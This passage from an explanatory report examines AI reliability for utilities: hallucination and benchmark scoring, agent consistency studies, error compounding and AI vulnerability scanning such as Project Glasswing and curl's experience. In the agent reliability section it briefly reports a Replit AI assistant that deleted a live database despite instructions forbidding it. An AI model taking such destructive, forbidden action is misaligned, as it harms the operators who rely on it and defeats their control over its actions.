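Rarity does not explain every error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theory's definition of truth is also narrow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory builds on an earlier framework in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model that repeated an outdated manual would not be hallucinating by this definition, but it could still mislead an operator.

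*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proves that pretrained models must hallucinate if they match the statistics of their training text. The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

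### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain more, but most tests discourage it. The same four researchers published a peer-reviewed version of their argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It opens with the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which they put to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. None of the three abstained, and all were wrong. One answered with a mathematical method, another with an investment fund and the third with a shopping group.

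Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and finished models, so the scoring encourages guessing in their products too.

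OpenAI's o4-mini answers more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2 per cent.

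When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent and its error rate to 76.7 per cent. So if a vendor adds "always give an answer" to a product's hidden instructions, the model could guess more often than a customer would expect from its published score.

### Four faults that need separate tests

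"Hallucination" often covers several faults, and a test for one may miss the others.

| Fault | Example at the waterworks | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A firmware version, or a software flaw, that does not exist | An independent reference |
| Contradiction of the supplied text | The log shows 3 failed logins, the summary 30 | The supplied text |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the one login that succeeded | A list, made beforehand, of what the answer must contain |
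| Different answers to the same question | The tool dismisses an alert on one run and escalates it on the next | Several runs on identical input |

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting the letters in the question.

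Omission is the easiest of the four to miss, because every sentence of an incomplete summary may be true. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a legal benchmark with the software firm Harvey in which graders check each piece of work against a list of required points and against the source documents. Work with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it covers every point. A utility could grade alert summaries the same way.

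### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) tests factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software. It counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions.

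Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, which implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. These two figures imply an accuracy of about 59 per cent.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
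| Wrong | 22 | about 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | about 37 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | about 7% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly) | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 thus has both the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 69 per cent. That rate covers only the 32 questions the model did not get right, 22 of which it answered wrongly, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. For an operator who acts on whatever the model answers, the relevant figures are in the fifth row, where the two models differ by a factor of more than three.

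A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate in the current edition, at 4 per cent. In the previous edition, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably achieved this by declining most questions.

Scores have improved quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Comparisons with current scores are rough because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

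In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test four models, all of which have newer successors. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly and about 28 per cent wrongly, and left only 1 per cent unanswered. By Artificial Analysis's method, its hallucination rate would be about 97 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 37 per cent correctly and about 30 per cent wrongly, so its rate would be about 48 per cent. Gemini's hallucination rate would be twice Claude's, although Gemini answered nearly twice as many questions correctly and slightly fewer wrongly.

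These rates show that models that answer most questions correctly still give many wrong answers when they could have abstained. Like other published scores, they do not predict how often a model will misread the waterworks' own logs.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Agents act as well as answer, so a single accuracy figure conveys even less about them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and drew four dimensions of reliability from them:

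- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong;
- safety, how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Twelve metrics quantify these. To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the share p of successful runs, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04. Both are 60 per cent accurate, but an operator can learn which tasks to give the first agent.

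The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general assistance tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team had dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times, with the adjustable randomness switched off where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20 per cent probability.

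Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had just solved, and larger models were often only as consistent as smaller ones, or less consistent. The agents handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction changed the results of many models.

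Recent models did state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 times and does great damage on the hundredth.

The flat overall trend calls for some caution because most models already scored close to the maximum on tool failures and format changes, so those parts of the score could not rise much. The study also used only one software set-up per benchmark, used a language model to judge safety, and did not test deliberate attacks, which are to be expected in cyberdefence. The consistency finding depends least on these choices because it comes from repeating the same task.

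Consistency also matters more to a defender than to an attacker, as the Frenos test suggested. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of them will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90 per cent success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

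### Twenty steps in a row

Investigating the 3 a.m. login might take an agent 20 steps, among them finding the account, reading the firewall log, checking the vendor's maintenance schedule and comparing the controller's program with a saved copy. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one investigation in five would contain an error. The result is very sensitive to the accuracy of each step.

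| Each step right | 5 steps all right | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A 20-step chain would meet the chlorine trip's target of at most one failure in 200 only if each step failed no more than about once in 4,000 times.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in the same difficult cases, more investigations finish without an error, up to 99 per cent if all 20 steps always fail together. The share can't fall below 80 per cent, because 20 error chances of 1 per cent each add up to at most 20 per cent. Independent errors would give about 82 per cent, which is close to that minimum.

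Correction makes a much larger difference. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent then repeats the step correctly, the error rate per step falls to 0.1 per cent and the chain succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Correction works best for visible errors. An agent can retry when a log server returns an error message, but if it confuses two accounts with similar names, nothing prompts it to recheck, and every later step may build on the mistake.

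### Retrieval, repeated sampling and confidence thresholds

With retrieval, a program searches the utility's manuals and records for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. This suits facts that are rare in the training text, such as a firmware version. A person can also check the answer against the passage. Kalai and colleagues list retrieval among the effective remedies, though their experiment did not measure its effect.

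A model that searches documents before answering can still be wrong. The search may return the manual for a similar controller, the manual may be out of date, or the answer may not be in any document. Even with the right page, the model may contradict it or leave out a warning. Suppose the search finds the right page for 95 questions in 100 and the model reads it correctly 98 per cent of the time (invented figures). About 93 answers would be right, and about two would be wrong despite the correct page. Whether the other five were harmless would depend on whether the model declined to answer when the page was missing.

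Repeated sampling treats an answer as doubtful when a model answers the same question inconsistently. In the SimpleQA experiment of February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the program returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". The table gives the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores and rounded.

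| Model | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after | No answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and about one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions, which lowers accuracy and makes the check look unattractive on an ordinary leaderboard. Most of the remaining errors are probably cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Independent guesses among many possibilities would seldom agree, so the number of repeated errors suggests a common cause in the model itself. Asking the same model a third time would remove few of them.

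A confidence threshold makes the model abstain unless its answer is likely enough to be right. The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs L, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is better than abstaining, worth zero, when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer is penalised L times as much as a correct one is rewarded, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 per cent for L = 1, or above 90 per cent for L = 9. If the harm to a utility from wrongly dismissing an intrusion is 99 times the benefit of a correct dismissal, the threshold is 99 per cent.

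Kalai and colleagues wrote such thresholds into the questions, and the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-5's score (right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions) rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the two-answer check raised the scores to 0.30 and 0.26. But without the check, all four models had negative scores at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, which means that the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold. They were therefore answering questions on which they should have abstained.

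Stated confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which answers to accept. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them, a 70 per cent threshold accepts everything and a 90 per cent threshold rejects everything. A threshold helps only if confidence is higher on the successes than on the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at separating the two on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse. A utility would therefore have to set the threshold from results on its own alerts, as some response-planning methods do to guarantee a limit on errors. It would also need someone to handle the cases where the tool abstains, which were 30 to 49 per cent of questions in the two-answer experiment.

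## Finding and fixing software flaws

The pump controller and operator's screen at a waterworks run software that other companies wrote, partly from open-source components. A flaw in one component might let an intruder crash the controller or log in without a password. An AI tool that looks for such flaws works on a copy of the code, so its mistakes can't affect the pumps unless someone installs a bad patch. Its mistakes still waste people's time, and a correct finding doesn't protect the waterworks until the corrected software is running there.

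### From a suspicion to an installed patch

| Step | What AI does | What a program can check | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the code | Reads files and follows data between them | Which files the tool opened | A missed flaw stays hidden until someone else finds it |
| Form a candidate | Describes a suspected flaw and its location | Whether that code exists | The code does something other than the description claims |
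| Reproduce it | Writes an input meant to trigger the flaw | Whether the program crashes | Nothing happens, or only in an artificial set-up |
| Judge severity | Rates the likely harm | Very little | The software's developers give a lower rating |
| Report it | Explains the flaw and its cause | Some duplicates | Developers receive long reports or old news |
| Write a patch | Proposes changed code | Whether the new code compiles | The patch closes one route and leaves another open |
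| Test the patch | Runs old tests and writes new ones | Whether the trigger still works and the old tests pass | A function without a test stops working |
| Install it | Helps to plan the work | Which version is running | Equipment behaves differently |

Older scanners mostly search for known patterns. Anthropic's commercial scanner, Claude Security, traces how data moves between parts of a program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*. For each finding, it reports its confidence, the severity, the likely impact and a way to reproduce the flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that AI tools, unlike older ones, can detect when a comment and the code beside it disagree, compare code with a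 protocol's specification, and find wrong assumptions about other people's libraries.

The third step separates two kinds of flaw. One is the memory error, in which a program writes outside the space reserved for its data. A monitoring tool can stop the program when this happens, and anyone can repeat the run. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), says that a report with a working demonstration leaves engineers little to do because they can verify it right away.

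A logic flaw often causes no crash. For example, a scanner might report that the vendor's account on the PLC can change the chlorine limit. A test can confirm that the account has this access, but the access is a flaw only if the manufacturer didn't intend vendors to have it. If nobody wrote down what the manufacturer intended, no program can check whether the access is a flaw.

Severity also depends on intentions and circumstances. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced developers handled three or four reports a week, spending from hours to several days assessing each one. For the small fraction that were real security flaws, they agreed a severity with the person who reported it and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they understood the problem. A confirmed flaw then usually gets a CVE, an entry in the international catalogue of known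 vulnerabilities.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tested most of these steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which announced its final results in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. In the final, seven teams' systems, which combined language models with conventional analysis tools, worked without human help. The systems earned points for finding inputs that triggered a flaw, and for writing patches that stopped those inputs from triggering it and left the program working.

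By DARPA's count, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

DARPA could count the flaws that every system missed because it had planted them. This isn't possible when scanning ordinary software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. But the total of 54 combines the results of seven systems, so a utility using only one should expect fewer. The contest also favoured flaws that a program can trigger and recognise automatically, and its cost figure excludes the cost of having people review each patch before it is used.

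### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. About 50 partners searched their own software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which is the only part of the project that outsiders can follow in detail.

The scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. More than a third of the assessed findings were therefore either false or less serious than the model had rated them.

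Anthropic expected the 6,202 candidates to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. This estimate applies the 62.4 per cent rate from the 1,752 assessed findings to all the candidates, which is reasonable only if the assessed findings resemble the rest.

By the same date, Anthropic had told projects about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and the projects had patched 75, or 14 per cent. The share was low partly because many reports were recent. But several maintainers, who look after open-source projects and are often volunteers, said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reports that high or critical flaws take an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably covers only patched flaws, in which case it will rise as the slower cases are completed.

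### The November figures

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives these counts for 2 November. They cover findings of every severity from all of Anthropic's models. The percentages are recalculated from the counts.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 4.9% |
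| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by the projects | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 63 per cent of which had not gone through an outside firm. They had patched 12.4 per cent of the reported findings. Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

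Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a coded entry for each finding, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the finding. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, equal to 19.4 per cent of the candidates. The security company VulnCheck sorted the entries by status, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) published the counts.

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
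| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |

The 4,866 reported findings are 92 per cent of the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn, and 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reports them as almost 13 per cent of the 5,276 entries. The 217 fixed findings are 0.57 per cent of the candidates, but the magazine puts them at less than 0.5 per cent. It also describes the 5,276 entries as validated, although many went to maintainers without an outside review.

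The ledger and the dashboard nearly match on how many findings maintainers have received. The ledger's 4,866 reported and 217 fixed entries total 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's count. They differ more on patches, with 217 in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the project has released a fix, whether or not the maintainers replied, so the ledger probably still lists the other 412 as reported. Publication delays may explain this, since Anthropic generally withholds the details of a flaw until around 45 days after a patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in September, 202 against 421, and suspected poor checking of the ledger. The dashboard's 629 is the better count of patched flaws, though it comes from Anthropic alone.

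### What the 94.2 per cent counts

Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real (6,009 of 6,376). This is a measure of precision, although statisticians normally use "true positive rate" to mean recall. It does not measure how many flaws the model missed.

The rate also leaves out the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, 83 per cent of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so those reviewed are not a random sample. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, objected in April that outsiders could not judge the model without knowing how many false alarms its unfiltered output contains. It cites research in which similar models that found nearly every real flaw also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that developers had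 already corrected. The November rate addresses only part of this objection, because it covers about one candidate in six.

The true-positive rate includes flaws that lead to no new fix. Someone had already reported some of them, and maintainers are unlikely to fix others, for example because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because the maintainers' verdicts come later, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

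VulnCheck questions how the share of reviewed findings confirmed as real could rise from 90.8 per cent in May to 94.2 per cent in November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The rise is arithmetically possible. If the counts are cumulative, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 findings they reviewed in between, or 95.7 per cent. Duplicates do not lower the rate because they count as real. The rate is therefore a fair measure of whether the model describes real faults, but it poorly reflects how much new work the findings create for maintainers.

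Severity ratings raise a similar problem. On the November dashboard, the firms' ratings match the model's exactly for 88 per cent of 1,868 findings, and the firms kept 96 per cent of the model's high or critical findings in those two grades. Agreement is far closer than in May, but the comparison covers only findings in the ledger. If Anthropic enters the most serious confirmed flaws first, findings that the firms downgraded will be underrepresented there. Maintainers' ratings have differed more from the model's. In Garrity's September comparison of findings rated by both, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

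### Firefox and curl

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A list of fixed flaws should contain almost no false alarms, because the developers have already dropped the findings they rejected, but it does not show how many candidate findings they had to read.

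Stenberg instead started from everything the tool reported. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent him a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

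Curl later joined OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. It sends findings to maintainers without human review. On 5 November the project received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
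| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

These figures replace an interim count cited by VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine. In that count, the curl project had confirmed six of 34 reports as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. Most of the rejected reports described real bugs that the project did not consider vulnerabilities.

The first two rows together account for 41 of the 45 reports, so 91 per cent identified a real problem. That is close to the rates Anthropic reports for its reviewed findings. Only 11 per cent identified what curl considers a vulnerability. Much of the apparent conflict between curl's experience and Anthropic's statistics therefore comes from different definitions of a correct finding. The same pattern appears at wolfSSL, which makes an encryption library. It received 74 reports, of which two were false and five led to CVEs, according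 to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

Other differences between Firefox and curl probably matter too. A browser constantly opens pages written by strangers, so a memory error in it is more likely to be a security problem. Mozilla's developers ran the model on their own code, whereas curl's developers received finished reports from outside. Curl's developers had also raised their threshold for classifying a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, which left fewer easy flaws to find.

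Stenberg wrote in May that AI analysers find far more flaws than older ones, though he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than its rivals. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* reports that one of those rivals, AISLE, found six of the 18 flaws that curl fixed in a single release in 2026. Stenberg explains in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that curl joined OSS Scanner because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl.

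Stenberg complains about the workload. The reports were too long, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix on 18 November, and users had never run into most of them. On 26 October, curl began asking people to report all low- and medium-severity bugs in public, so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says that an "avalanche" of reports from all sources had pushed the main developers to their limit. He is considering whether curl should stay in the scanner programme if the findings remain so trivial.

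Before launching the scanner, Anthropic asked professional testers to check 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They accepted 85, found that 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and rejected one. None of curl's 45 reports was rated above medium, so the two results cover findings of different severity. A project that receives all of the scanner's findings should expect results closer to curl's.

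### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Patrick Garrity, calls the project's results a failure. Garrity counted 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Between September and November the project added nearly 12,000 candidates, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

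The last figure depends on his choice of source. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Low exploitation may mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that projects fixed them in time.

The number of duplicates on Anthropic's dashboard jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated other findings of its own. Anthropic then stopped counting these duplicates, so three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November. This explanation answers Garrity's criticism that the jump was a sign that other researchers had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. However, it supports a different criticism, because maintainers had apparently received reports of many flaws twice. Garrity's worry is also justified on a smaller scale, since in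 September he found 18 published cases in which the project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) replies that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic says its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after one month. Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than it would expect from human testers. These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them against a list of patches, so they are weak evidence on either side.

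VulnCheck, Anthropic and Cornelißen agree that AI finds real flaws faster than people can confirm and patch them, although all three have something to gain from their version of events. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and it advertises this below Garrity's September analysis. Anthropic sells a scanner. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws himself. He reports that someone checked each of its 120 findings before sending it, and that projects have fixed 80 per cent of them.

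### Patches that pass their tests

AI can also write the patch. A few of the patches that came with the 45 curl reports were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a developer had to work through the report and write the fix. In the completely wrong report, the tool recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

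A mechanical test might not have caught this. The usual tests confirm that the triggering input no longer causes a crash and that the project's existing tests still pass, but they do not cover behaviour nobody wrote a test for. Suppose a patch makes the waterworks' PLC reject messages above a certain length, and the operator's twelve-year-old screen sometimes sends slightly longer ones. The patched controller passes every test at the factory, but at the plant the screen occasionally stops showing the water level in the tower. Extra checks in a patch may also slow the program down, and a controller has to finish its calculations in time.

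Anthropic's terms for OSS Scanner warn that a proposed patch may break the code, and they limit the company's liability to $1,000. In Claude Security, a person has to review and approve every patch before it is applied, according to TNW (2026). This review is limited by the reviewer's knowledge of the equipment, and reviewers who see hundreds of good patches may stop looking closely.

Patching a safety function such as the chlorine trip takes more work, because even after a one-line change, engineers must reassess which earlier reliability tests still count.

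### Components inside industrial equipment

Many of the flaws that Glasswing found are in libraries, components that other programs include. One was in wolfSSL's library, which billions of devices use to encrypt connections and check who is at the other end. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that devices use to prove their identity. A plant controller with such a flaw might accept an impostor's connection as if it came from the vendor's server. WolfSSL has fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer still has to put the new version into its products.

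Anthropic's November list contains 13 published CVEs for wolfSSL, which cover 12 separate findings. It also contains a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source library for a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data, and two more in Suricata, a program that defenders use to detect intrusions. Equipment often arrives without a list of the libraries inside, so a utility may have all three pieces of software without knowing it and would have to ask the manufacturer.

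Glasswing's public figures cover open-source projects, whose code Anthropic could read. They don't show how well a model like Mythos finds flaws in controller software, much of which is private and unusual. Schneier and Lie expect such a model to perform worst on that software, because it learned mostly from widely used programs. They add that an attacker who knows industrial systems well could make up for this weakness. One reader of their essay replied that industrial software is so insecure that finding its flaws hardly requires a model this capable.

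### Who can use the restricted models

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, mostly large technology companies. In June it added around 150 more from over 15 countries, including power and water organisations. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names Samsung, Okta and NATO among the new organisations but does not name any utilities.

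Hitachi, which makes control systems for power, railways and other infrastructure, also joined in June. According to Hitachi (2026), it is a founding partner of Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began on 8 October and works through companies that already supply infrastructure operators. A small waterworks may benefit more from a manufacturer's access than from its own, because the manufacturer has the controller's source code and can change it, while the waterworks usually has neither the code nor staff who can read it.

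Other programmes offer less restricted tools. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* describes usage credits of up to $100,000 for smaller public bodies, and possibly more for those that oversee power, water or transit. Recipients can spend the credits on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Security, among other tools. OpenAI's Daybreak for America is similar.

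Anthropic has since made a newer restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, available through Claude Security. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that customers can scan with the model without getting direct access to it. The announcement also offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. Some of these grants are for patching, which addresses the shortage more directly than another scan would, but credits pay for computing and not for a maintainer's time.

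### Why a plant may wait months

The waterworks may be slow to install even a perfect patch. Hitachi points out that infrastructure cannot tolerate long downtime, so it is hard to shut a system down for a patch. The waterworks might be able to stop its controller only in a season of low demand, with the tower full and staff ready to run the pumps by hand. It may also need approval from the manufacturer, which could otherwise stop supporting the controller. If it has no spare controller, it will first test the patch on the one that runs the town's water supply.

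Suppose the maintainers of a software library used in a waterworks' programmable logic controller (PLC) release a fix today. The manufacturer takes 60 days to build and test new software for the PLC, the waterworks takes 30 days to try it out, and the next suitable shutdown is 90 days later. The PLC gets the patch after 180 days (these durations are invented). If whoever found the flaw publishes the details 45 days after the first fix, as is common, attackers can study it for 135 days while the PLC is still vulnerable. AI may shorten the early steps, but it does little to shorten the wait for a shutdown.

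POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing* warns grid operators that their time to prepare is shrinking, because attackers will soon have similar AI models. A hasty update can stop a plant just as an intruder can, so installing every patch at once is not a solution. For each flaw, a utility has to decide whether an attacker could reach the affected device and what would happen if one did. A moderate flaw in the remote-access gateway may need patching before a severe flaw in a controller that no outside connection can reach, which may safely wait for a planned shutdown.

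Anthropic advises defenders to also use measures that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second login factor and complete logs. At the waterworks, taking the PLC off the public internet and turning its key switch would reduce the danger from both undiscovered flaws and those on Anthropic's list.

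## Detecting intrusions from plant and network data

While the waterworks waits months for a patch, it can use an anomaly detector to watch for signs that someone is exploiting the flaw. The detector's errors are easier to count than a language model's because it classifies every minute of operation as normal or anomalous.

### From normal readings to an alarm

An engineer first records the plant in normal operation. At the waterworks, this might mean several weeks of tower levels, mains pressures, chlorine readings and pump states. The recording need not contain attacks. Industrial processes repeat themselves, and normal data are usually easier to collect than a varied set of attacks, as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out. But if an intruder was already active during the recording, the detector may learn the intruder's behaviour as normal.

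A model then learns to predict each reading from earlier ones, or to compress the readings and reconstruct them. When the well pump is running, the model might predict that the water level in the tower will rise 2 centimetres in the next ten minutes. If it falls 1 centimetre instead, the error is 3 centimetres.

The next step turns the errors of all the sensors into one score. Centimetres of water and milligrams of chlorine are not comparable, so the program divides each error by its usual size. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, then take the largest result as the score. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, also allow for errors that normally rise and fall together:

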